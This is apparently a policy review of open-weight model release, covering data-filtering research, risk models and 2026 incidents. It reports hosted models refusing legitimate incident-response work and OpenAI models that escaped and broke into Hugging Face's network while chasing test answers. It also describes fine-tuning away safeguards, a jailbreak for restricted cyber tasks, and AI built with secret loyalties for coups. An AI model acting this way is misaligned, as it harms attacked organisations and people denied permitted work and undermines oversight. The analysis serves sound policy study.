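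O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can search for such documents could also read them without the model. This is a fair point about simple facts, but it is weaker for a novice who needs help to understand a technical paper or combine several, which is where a capable model would be most useful.

The researchers expect filtering training data to work for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, and less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. Cybersecurity looks like a difficult case too, because attacking software draws heavily on ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer can't filter out of a model it wants programmers to use.

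Partial filtering of training data may have no effect. OpenAI removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount, and found no substantial difference in biology.

### How much fine-tuning it takes to undo a filter

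Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculate that one of the full ten-thousand-step fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in rented computing. They describe the lost ability as recovered by the end of such a run, whereas O'Brien and colleagues report that the models resisted up to that point. The disagreement has limited practical importance, because even a run ten times as long would cost only about $500.

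O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier to attackers, but they have more hope that good training data will be hard to find. The dataset and questions they used cost their makers more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. Nobody has measured how much less effective an attack becomes with poorer data, so the size of this barrier is unknown.

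Filtering training data offers little protection when the removed data is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in protein sequences. This made the models worse at predictions about viruses but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for a model with 3 billion weights, cost between $47 and $79 and, by a rough estimate, used less than half a percent of the computing power of the original training.

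Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a more precise filter that hides individual words and phrases but keeps the rest of the document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30.

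They then counted how many tokens of medical text it took to restore each model. It took 13 times as many after filtering by token as after unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after training. After filtering whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues had done, it took only 1.5 times as many. The two sets of experiments used different subjects, models and measures of recovery, so the small margin doesn't refute *Deep Ignorance*, but it suggests that the tenfold advantage depends on the details of the experiment.

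The largest gain over filtering alone comes from *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026). Its method filters documents and also, at regular intervals during training, pushes the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical text. The table shows how many million fine-tuning tokens each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical articles.

| Method | Model with 113 million weights | Model with 1,030 million weights |
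|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 0.39 | 2.09 |

At the larger size, recovery took about 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone, and suppression caused very little loss in general ability. Its advantage grew with model size, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some of the settings for the largest model. The advantage was less clear on medical questions than on medical text. By the end of their longest attack, the model with suppression scored at least as well on the questions as the one with filtered tokens.

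In absolute terms, even this is a low barrier. Training a model uses about six operations per weight per token, so recovery took

$$6 \times (1.03 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.09 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{16}$$

operations, or roughly half a minute on one data-centre processor. A model this small never knew much medicine, so there was little to recover, and the figure can't predict the cost for a large model. The growth with size is the promising part of the result, if it continues.

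Roland and colleagues took a different approach, which might let a developer publish weights without a dangerous skill while keeping it in a private version. During training, they direct most of what the model learns about virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics into separate modules. Deleting a module leaves a model that behaves much like one trained on filtered data and resists fine-tuning about as well. They tested this resistance with only about half a million tokens, and they expect an attacker with more data to recover part of the skill.

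With this method, a developer could use a single training run to produce both a public model without the virology module and a complete version for approved laboratories. That would make it easier to publish the rest of the model safely. But the developer would still decide who gets the removed skill, so control over access to it would be as concentrated as with a closed model.

### What other researchers have confirmed

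Several groups have independently shown that a determined user can remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning it. The evidence that filtering lasts longer than unlearning is also fairly good, since O'Brien and colleagues, Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues all found it with different models and subjects. The size of the advantage is much less certain. Rathi and Radford found a thirteenfold advantage for filtering tokens, while the advantage in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model was about 1.5-fold, although the unlearned model's documents had also been filtered in that comparison. Glarou and Jaggi's result is too recent for anyone to have had much time to repeat it.

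Filtering also seems to remove more ability as models get larger, in both protein and language models. It is less clear whether that ability is harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford found that recovery took a smaller share of the original training data as their models grew, while Maiwald and colleagues found that it took a larger share. These two trends give opposite forecasts for a frontier model.

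These filtering studies all used models with at most 6.9 billion weights. Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large, and repeating the experiment once at that size would cost as much as training a new frontier model. Filtering is cheap enough that developers of open models have little reason not to do it for subjects such as biological weapons. But until someone tests it on a much larger model, a developer deciding whether to publish a model should assume that a well-funded attacker could restore what the filter removed.

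## Who gains when a model is released or withheld

A developer that publishes a model's weights should assume that some users will remove the safeguards. How much harm this adds depends on what those users could have done anyway. A criminal group that already runs a comparable model gains little from another. A hospital's security team that lacks such a model could gain a great deal, and so could a teenager who wants to break into the hospital's network.

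### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that studies of misuse should measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add. They ask researchers to describe the threat, the risk and defences that exist without open models, the evidence that open models add to the risk, how easily defenders could respond, and the remaining uncertainties. They checked seven earlier studies, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six did not fully cover these points. Those six studies did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though their conclusions may still be right.

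The team then applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers have had tools for this for decades and defenders can run the same models on their own code, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can fine-tune an open image generator on photographs of someone, many generators run on a phone, and nobody can recall the copies.

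The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, when the team knew of no evidence that malicious users had used open models to automate the search for them. The team also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have since become able to carry out long simulated attacks, so the judgement needs redoing, even if the method is sound.

The estimated risk of releasing a model also depends on what it is compared with. A new open model may add little risk compared with the open models people already have, but a lot compared with a hosted version whose developer watches for abuse. Kapoor and colleagues accept either comparison, as long as researchers don't assume the hosted version's safeguards always work. They also say their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits against the risk.

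### Three groups and how long they wait

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) tries to weigh the effects of releasing or withholding a model, using a mathematical model of three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign one. Opportunistic adversaries misuse whatever is easy to get. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect systems, often with little money.

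The developer can keep the model under its control, give selected defenders a head start before publishing the weights, publish immediately with safeguards, or publish immediately with minimal restrictions. If it keeps control, the other groups may still find a substitute, meaning a model good enough for the same purpose. Commey assumes that a group without one always has the same chance of finding one in the next moment. If that chance is $\lambda$ per year, the probability $P$ that the group is still without a substitute after $t$ years falls according to

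$$\frac{dP}{dt} = -\lambda P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad P(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and the average wait is $1/\lambda$ years. Release gives the group a capability worth $q$ immediately. By time $t$ it would have had that capability anyway with probability $1 - e^{-\lambda t}$, so the expected capability that release adds is

$$\Delta C = q - q\left(1-e^{-\lambda t}\right) = q\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Commey's baseline rate is 0.70 for defenders, an average wait of 1.43 years, and 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, an average of 1.05 years. Opportunists have few ways to find a substitute, so their rate is close to zero. If the capability is worth one unit to everyone, release adds these amounts:

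| Group | Rate per year | After six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Opportunistic adversaries | About 0 | About 1 | About 1 | About 1 |

Withholding a model holds defenders back more than the sophisticated adversaries it is supposed to stop if those adversaries find substitutes faster and the capability is equally useful to both groups. Commey's rates for how quickly each group finds substitutes are illustrative, and he doesn't present them as measurements.

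### From capability to harm

The largest numbers in the table belong to the opportunists, and a unit of capability does not translate into the same amount of harm or protection in everyone's hands. Commey compares

$$\phi_D\,\Delta C_D \quad\text{with}\quad \phi_S\,\Delta C_S + \phi_O\,\Delta C_O + I$$

Here $\phi_D$ is the harm that defenders prevent per unit, $\phi_S$ and $\phi_O$ are the harms that sophisticated and opportunistic adversaries cause per unit, and $I$ is the expected loss from being unable to recall the weights.

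Suppose $I$ is zero, and defenders prevent exactly as much harm with a unit as sophisticated adversaries cause. After one year, release reduces harm only if opportunists as a group do less than 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11 times as much harm per unit. In Commey's baseline, the capability is worth slightly less to defenders (0.95) and slightly more to sophisticated adversaries (1.10). The two amounts then become 0.47 and 0.43, so modest changes to two guesses more than halve the limit for opportunists, to about 0.05.

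The rates could also be reversed. With a rate of 0.2 for sophisticated adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 units to the adversaries and 0.22 to the defenders. Commey offers this as a boundary case, but it may describe many commercial models fairly well. An average wait of more than a year for defenders fits a model that its developer reserves for a few approved customers, but not one that any hospital can subscribe to on the first day.

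The opportunists' rate of zero is doubtful for a different reason. Open models have recently trailed closed ones by roughly three to eight months, and when another developer publishes a comparable model, opportunists can download it on the same day as everyone else. If a comparable model takes six months to appear on average, the opportunists' rate is 2 per year, and after a year the original release would have added only 0.14 units. Commey's equations leave out such releases because they treat each group's wait as independent of the others'.

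This makes release look fairly harmless for a developer whose model is no better than existing open ones. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a developer about to publish the first open model at a new level of capability, because that release gives everyone access they would otherwise have had to wait for.

Commey's full model adds the wider benefits of access, such as privacy, competition and local control, and gives extra weight to large gaps between attackers and defenders. At the baseline values, a head start for defenders followed by publication scores best, at −1.07. Immediate publication with safeguards scores −1.11, controlled access −1.46 and immediate publication with minimal restrictions −1.96. Safeguards improve the score for immediate publication even though users can remove them, largely because Commey assumes that they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and make defenders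 only 13 percent less effective.

Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values. Publication with safeguards came first in 44 percent of them, the head start in 31 percent, controlled access in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares depend on the range of values tried, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access came first in 8 percent of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32 percent when they were wide.

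To decide whether to release or withhold a real model, a developer would need to know how quickly sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders could each find a substitute, how long defenders take to turn access into protection, and how much protection wider participation adds. It would also need to know how often hosted services refuse legitimate security work, how many people would attack only if the model were free to download, and how much damage they would do. Commey reports that none of these quantities has been measured. The number of new attackers seems the most urgent to study, since a small change in the harm they do can reverse the result.

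### When a head start helps defenders

A head start protects people only if the selected defenders finish installing their protection before sophisticated adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate of $\mu$ per year and the head start lasts $\tau$ years, the probability of success is

$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda_S}\left(1-e^{-(\mu+\lambda_S)\tau}\right)$$

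where $\lambda_S$ is the sophisticated adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline $\mu$ of 2.5, a three-month head start succeeds 42 percent of the time and a one-year head start 70 percent. An unlimited one succeeds only 72 percent of the time, because adversaries sometimes find a substitute first. Most of the protection comes early.

The baseline calculation still favours a head start of 1.72 years. Its later months hardly improve the defenders' chances of finishing first, so they must be worthwhile mainly because they delay opportunistic misuse and the loss of control over the weights.

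Slow defenders gain much less from a head start. With a $\mu$ of 0.5 and adversaries who find substitutes at a rate of 4, a one-year head start succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer one hardly helps. Commey therefore recommends tying publication to progress, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. Even then, a programme that reaches only large technology companies could meet its targets while small hospitals remain exposed.

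### Openness and the control of advanced AI

The developer itself could also abuse the model, or a government could take it over. Commey represents these dangers as a single cost of controlled access, set to zero at the baseline. Across the 2,048 combinations, controlled access won 26 percent of the time when this cost was in the lowest quarter of its range and 13 percent when it was in the highest. People who worry about concentrated power would start with a high cost.

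*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, argues that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. If every developer has the same methods, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them can stay near the frontier. By openness Bostrom mainly means publishing source code and research findings, but much of the argument also applies to weights. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for founding OpenAI in 2015, arguing that no small group could have AI superpowers if everyone had them.

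A close race also makes it harder for a developer to pause for safety work. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build, and the work can start only once the rest of the system is finished. A developer with a year's lead can build it and still be ahead. One with a month's lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it, and the more rivals there are, the more likely one of them is to go ahead without the mechanism. Bostrom concludes that this closer competition probably increases existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a permanently ruined future) on balance.

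Bostrom sees a case for being open early and closing later, since much of what developers publish now will have spread anyway by the time the most dangerous systems arrive. But a developer that keeps the option of closing hasn't committed to sharing advanced AI, and the hope of such sharing was one of the main reasons for openness. Meta's switch to a closed model in 2026 and its partial return to openness show how easily a company can use that option.

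Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union is more optimistic. In *Open vs. Closed* (2025), he argues that open research spreads scarce expertise and makes it less likely that any company or country will dominate language models. He also points out that outsiders can look for censorship in an open model and try to remove it, as the search company Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. This limits a dominant developer's control over what people read, though Stanley is unsure how thoroughly such retraining works.

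### Could open weights prevent a seizure of power?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes a more extreme danger, the use of AI to seize power. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could do enough of their work that their refusal would no longer stop a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that everyone else trusts. Or a small group could keep the best systems for planning, hacking and weapons design to itself.

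Open weights help most against one group having exclusive access to powerful AI, because other people would have similar systems. They may help a little against secret loyalties, since outsiders can examine a published model, but a well-hidden loyalty could be very hard to find, and an army might run a different version. They do nothing to stop a president from openly ordering the army to use systems that obey only him.

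To counter a group that hoards the best AI systems, opponents would need computers as well as weights. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) argues that AI performance increasingly depends on the computing power used while a model is answering, for example on longer reasoning. What a group can do with AI would then depend less on having the weights and more on having the hardware to run them.

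Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for running Kimi K3. A government with 100,000 could set up about 1,560 such installations, while an opposition movement that managed to rent 640 could set up ten. Both would have the same model, but the government could do 156 times as much work with it.

Much of the opposition to a coup could come from institutions that do own data centres, such as rival companies and foreign governments, and published weights would let them run the model on those machines immediately. Bostrom adds that computing power is spread fairly widely and largely follows existing wealth and political power. That is more reassuring to someone who fears a small company with a secret breakthrough than to someone who fears a head of state, because governments can control the data centres on their own territory.

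Scarce hardware also limits criminals who download a model, and Ord expects both the benefits and the dangers of open weights to shrink. The dangers may shrink less, because a would-be poisoner might need only one good answer, while resisting a government could take thousands of copies of a model working continuously.

The other difficulty is that a group planning to seize power would presumably not publish its best model, so everyone else would have to rely on older or weaker ones. At the pace Mozilla estimates for closed models, a model six months ahead can complete tasks about twice as long. An opponent with the older model could still do a lot. If AI systems sped up AI research until the length of these tasks doubled every month, the same lead would mean tasks 64 times as long, and the older model might be of little use.

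A better model doesn't by itself give a group command of troops. If a coup depends on installing AI throughout an army, preparing it could take years, and by then others would have comparable models. Stanley also doubts that any organisation could keep a breakthrough secret for long. But a group that needs AI only for hacking and planning could act much faster, and a coup can be over in days.

Open weights would therefore make some seizures of power harder, mainly slow ones whose opponents have plenty of hardware, but they can't reliably prevent one. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose more direct measures, including rules against AI systems that serve one person, checks for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for several independent parties. With such access, a legislature or court could use the current model instead of last year's.

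In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, computer scientist Andy Konwinski rejects "openness at all costs" and calls for a research commons to address the shortage of hardware. Universities, companies and public funders would share enough computing power to work at the frontier. He puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and accepts that the commons couldn't match the largest companies' budgets. It would still address the concentration of development directly, which publishing finished weights does not.

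### Irreversible harm

Spreading a capability widely also gives more people the chance to do something that nobody can undo. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and devastates the natural environment, while protection against it is prohibitively expensive. If $n$ people can make it and each has a probability $p$ of releasing it in a given year, the chance of at least one release is

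$$1-(1-p)^n$$

assuming that they act independently. With a $p$ of one in a thousand, ten people create a risk of about 1 percent a year, and a thousand people create a risk of 63 percent. The figures are invented, but they show why a capability that seems safe with a few careful organisations may not be safe with everyone.

One reply is that a closed developer can't prevent this either. *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (Krikorian, 2026) responds to Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who had told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". Krikorian points out that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and the people Amodei worries about can use somebody else's open model. Krikorian is Mozilla's chief technology officer and has an interest in open models, but he is right wherever an equally capable open model already exists. Where the closed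 model is well ahead, a criminal has to use the developer's service to get the same help, and the developer can then detect and block him.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the 2024 paper about marginal risk, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. A request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Spam filters, secure browsers and trained staff can stop the fraud regardless of who wrote the email.

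In biology, an attacker who gets good advice from a model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. If such measures stopped 99 percent of attempts, the risk from a thousand people in the example would fall from 63 percent to about 1 percent, the same as the risk from ten people without these measures.

With both the measures in place and only ten people, however, the risk would be about 0.01 percent. Better defences make release less dangerous, but not necessarily better than restriction. They also don't resolve Bostrom's example, because he assumes that protection costs too much.

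The case against restriction therefore has to rest on its drawbacks and on how short a delay it achieves. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI requires no material as hard to obtain as the enriched uranium in nuclear weapons, and that rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict open weights and even paid access, probably through licences, and a single discovery that made training cheaper could still make those restrictions ineffective.

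They prefer resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their main precedent is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. It has been far better than people at finding flaws for years, and anyone can download it, but defenders use it well because they know their own systems best. They concede that earlier changes of this kind were painful, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now poorly defended.

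In Commey's model, a three-month head start succeeds fairly often if defenders move quickly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but they object to relying on delay while neglecting everything else.

The deeper disagreement is about how dangerous AI could become. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it speculative that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe, but they acknowledge that if they are wrong, encouraging open models could make such a catastrophe more likely. In *AI is not normal technology*, a critic on the forum LessWrong rejects their view of AI but thinks their policy conclusions may still be right, because slowing down defenders would be especially dangerous if AI is not a normal technology.

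Resilience also needs money and cooperation from many parts of government, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the US record so far as underwhelming. A developer deciding whether to publish this year has to consider the defences that hospitals and power companies have now, which may be much weaker than the ones Kapoor and Narayanan recommend.

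## Case reports of lost access, defence and misuse

Commey's comparison of release and withholding depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how often hosted services refuse legitimate security work. A handful of cases show that some of the events people worry about have happened, though they can't supply those numbers. In 2026 a government order cut customers off from two closed models, and a dispute between companies nearly cut others off from several more. During an attack that summer, Hugging Face used an open-weight model after closed ones refused much of the work. Investigators have also linked several attacks to closed models, whose use leaves records that the use of downloaded models doesn't.

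### The US order to Anthropic

On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most advanced models. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied "whether inside or outside the United States" and that a US official confirmed the letter. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that even its foreign employees had to lose access.

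CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone to make sure it complied. A request to a hosted model comes from an account, which doesn't show the nationality of the person typing. A company's 500 employees may share one account, and its customers may use the model through its product without knowing it. To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to check the citizenship of all these people.

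The official reason was national security. Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, though the government gave it no specific details. The jailbreak allegedly let people get Fable 5's help with restricted cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that the administration acted after hearing of a jailbreak.

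Most public information about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic, which objected to the order. The two had clashed before, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). The label isn't evidence that the government had other motives for the order, though it may lead customers to suspect them.

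OpenAI agreed to restrictions shortly afterwards. Dawn reports that the company let the government approve every customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6. According to Forlini, the administration wanted the release of GPT-5.6 Sol restricted until OpenAI could offer assurances about its cyber safeguards. Customers didn't lose any model they were already using.

Both restrictions seem to have lasted weeks rather than months, at least for some customers. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July and that Hugging Face tried to use Fable while investigating an intrusion that month. Hugging Face described the investigation publicly on 16 July, so it must have had access to Fable again within 34 days of the order. Other customers, particularly those outside the United States, may have waited longer.

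### Whether users moved to open models

The order made some people think about open models. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of the music start-up Stems Labs, told Dawn that losing Fable had made him realise "it's almost like a drug", and called the episode a powerful moment for seeing open source as an alternative. Oren Michels, the head of Barndoor AI, said companies no longer buy from only one AI developer. Dawn doesn't report that either of them replaced Fable with an open model.

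Dawn also cites a fall in the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, from 55 percent in January to 33 percent in June. Most of that period came before the order, so the order can't explain most of the fall. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the order, and customers who switched to it that month may simply have wanted a cheap new model with an MIT licence.

For many customers, the obvious replacement for Fable was another closed model. Louie's *TAI #210* gives Artificial Analysis index scores of 60 for Fable 5, 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 51 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout, and existing Anthropic customers could switch to it without finding a new supplier. Customers who wanted protection from another order had more reason to download GLM-5.2.

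OpenRouter could test for an effect by comparing customers who had used Fable with similar customers who hadn't, in the weeks before and after 12 June. The effect might be small even if sudden withdrawals matter a great deal, because few companies could have built a product on Fable in three days. Withdrawing a model that thousands of products had used for a year would be much more disruptive.

Open weights would also help less if governments stopped developers from publishing the most capable models. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Dawn that China would not want models at Mythos's level to be open if they were considered risky.

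### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Cursor's coding tool lets programmers choose between models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying its models to the tool on 12 November.

OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It claimed that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, his AI company, violated OpenAI's terms. SpaceX now owns both businesses. OpenAI may have had other reasons to be unhelpful, because xAI's Grok models compete with its own and Musk had sued it for $150 billion.

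The contract gave OpenAI a limited period in which to cancel after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI gave the maximum notice, 76 days, but said it would not provide new models in the meantime, and its next model, Astra, was about to come out. A customer in this position can lose access to new models well before it loses the ones it already uses.

Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, said that OpenAI's models served about 5 percent of its user traffic (The Indian Express, *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*, 2026). He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, and 5 percent is an average that doesn't show how much some programmers relied on those models. But those programmers could have used their own OpenAI accounts inside Cursor and paid standard prices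 (Constantin, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, 2026).

The cut-off never took place. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. SpaceX renamed the tool Grok Build in late November, and on 2 December the companies announced a new agreement covering the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement had stronger protections for the use of its models and their outputs, but gave no details. *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

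Nobody outside the companies knows why OpenAI changed its mind. Clubic relays guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent data-centre space to OpenAI. It may also have helped that Cursor had alternatives. Cursor had already built its Composer 2 model on the open weights of Kimi K2.5, so it could offer a coding model that OpenAI didn't control. But it also offered closed models from other developers, which would have given it bargaining power even if nobody published weights.

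Cursor's use of Chinese base models also carried some risk. In November, UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*, relaying a CNBC report, said that Cursor had told two committees of the US House of Representatives it would explore phasing them out. The committees had spent months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Having a model's weights protects a company from its supplier but much less from its own government. Moonshot could not disable Cursor's copy of Kimi K2.5, but Cursor could still decide that using it had become too politically risky.

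### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the passwords and other credentials involved, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

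The company first tried closed models through their developers' APIs. The analysis required sending them large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused "a large part of that work". Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data, and the credentials mentioned in it, inside the company.

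Some reports give GLM-5.2 more credit than Hugging Face does. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) and Forlini's first article both say that Hugging Face used the model to detect the breach as well as respond to it. Hugging Face writes that a monitoring system based on language models, which the company doesn't name, detected the intrusion. It mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the later analysis of the log.

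Hugging Face benefits from this story because its business depends on open models and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has opposed restrictions on them. But OpenAI has confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two companies' security teams made contact. Hugging Face's account is also more credible because the company wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

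David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued more broadly that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily. The case doesn't support this, because the safeguards that hindered Hugging Face may also stop attackers who have no good alternative, and one refused investigation can't show which effect is larger.

It is also unclear how much GLM-5.2 itself mattered, because Hugging Face hasn't published a comparison of several models on the same log or an estimate of the damage that a slower investigation would have allowed. A closed developer could also have prevented the refusals by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance and relaxing the safeguards for it, though the attacker's data would still have gone to another company.

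Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack. This is easier for a company that already has suitable hardware and staff who work with models every day. One reader of the disclosure asked whether a small company could manage with a Qwen model of 27 billion weights, and nobody who replied had tested it. A small hospital might get more help from a security firm that runs an open model for many clients.

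### Attacks with known and unknown models

When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had attacked it. It suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that the attacker was a combination of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, which had been trying to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. This was an accident rather than misuse, since nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. It still shows that a victim may be able to learn little about the model from the attack alone.

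OpenAI could identify its models because it had records of what they did. Forlini, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI employees began to notice signs of the escape over the weekend of 18 and 19 July. By then the attack had been over for several days and Hugging Face had already announced it. Keeping records doesn't guarantee that anyone will look at them in time. Afterwards, OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and stopped its own researchers from using it, an option the publisher of an open model would not have had.

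In three other cases, people appear to have used AI deliberately for attacks. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach*, a page on an online wiki, is the source for the first two in the table, and Forlini is the source for the third.

| Case | What happened | Model | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | A group linked to China targeted about 30 organisations | Anthropic's Claude Code | Anthropic |
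| Mexican government breach, February 2026 | One person attacked nine government bodies over about seven weeks | Two AI platforms | Gambit Security, a security company |
| Jadepuffer, July 2026 | An AI agent carried out a ransomware attack, which locks up a victim's data for payment | Not named | Sysdig, a security company |

Anthropic could report on GTG-1002 because the group was using its service. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach* explains that Gambit Security uncovered the Mexican case by recovering the attacker's materials. That method could also have identified a downloaded model. Sysdig called Jadepuffer the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, but nobody can count it as evidence for or against open weights because the model is unknown.

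These cases show that keeping a model closed does not prevent serious attacks, even though its developer can monitor how it is used. They can't show that closed models are more dangerous than open ones, because closed models have more users and their developers are much better able to notice misuse.

### Why misuse of open models is harder to count

A company that hosts a model can record each request and connect it to an account and often a payment. If a customer repeatedly asks for help with fraud, the company can investigate, ban the account and publish a report. When someone runs a downloaded model on a personal computer, no company receives the requests. The developer may know how often people downloaded the model, but not what they did with it.

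This difference can greatly distort the published cases. Suppose 100 criminals use closed models and another 100 run open models privately. Closed developers catch and report 40 of their users. Outside investigators identify the model in 10 percent of the remaining cases, which adds 6 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases. The public record then contains 46 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones, although misuse of the two was equally common.

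Many people use open models through hosting companies, which can monitor that use. These companies can ban a customer just as OpenAI can, though the customer can then use the same model through another host. A criminal who wanted to run a model as large as Kimi K3 privately would probably have to rent machines, and the rental company would know who paid, even if it never saw the requests.

Image generators small enough to run on a phone are much harder to monitor. Kapoor and colleagues judge that open models add considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, based on how easy the tools are to use. This judgement doesn't show how many people have been victims or how many of the images came from open models.

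The operators of a website that shares adapters could provide part of the missing evidence. They can see that someone has uploaded an adapter made to imitate a real person and how often others have downloaded it, but not what images those people made with it. Police can sometimes learn more by examining a suspect's computer, where they may find the model, the adapter and the images together, but they need some other lead to find the suspect.

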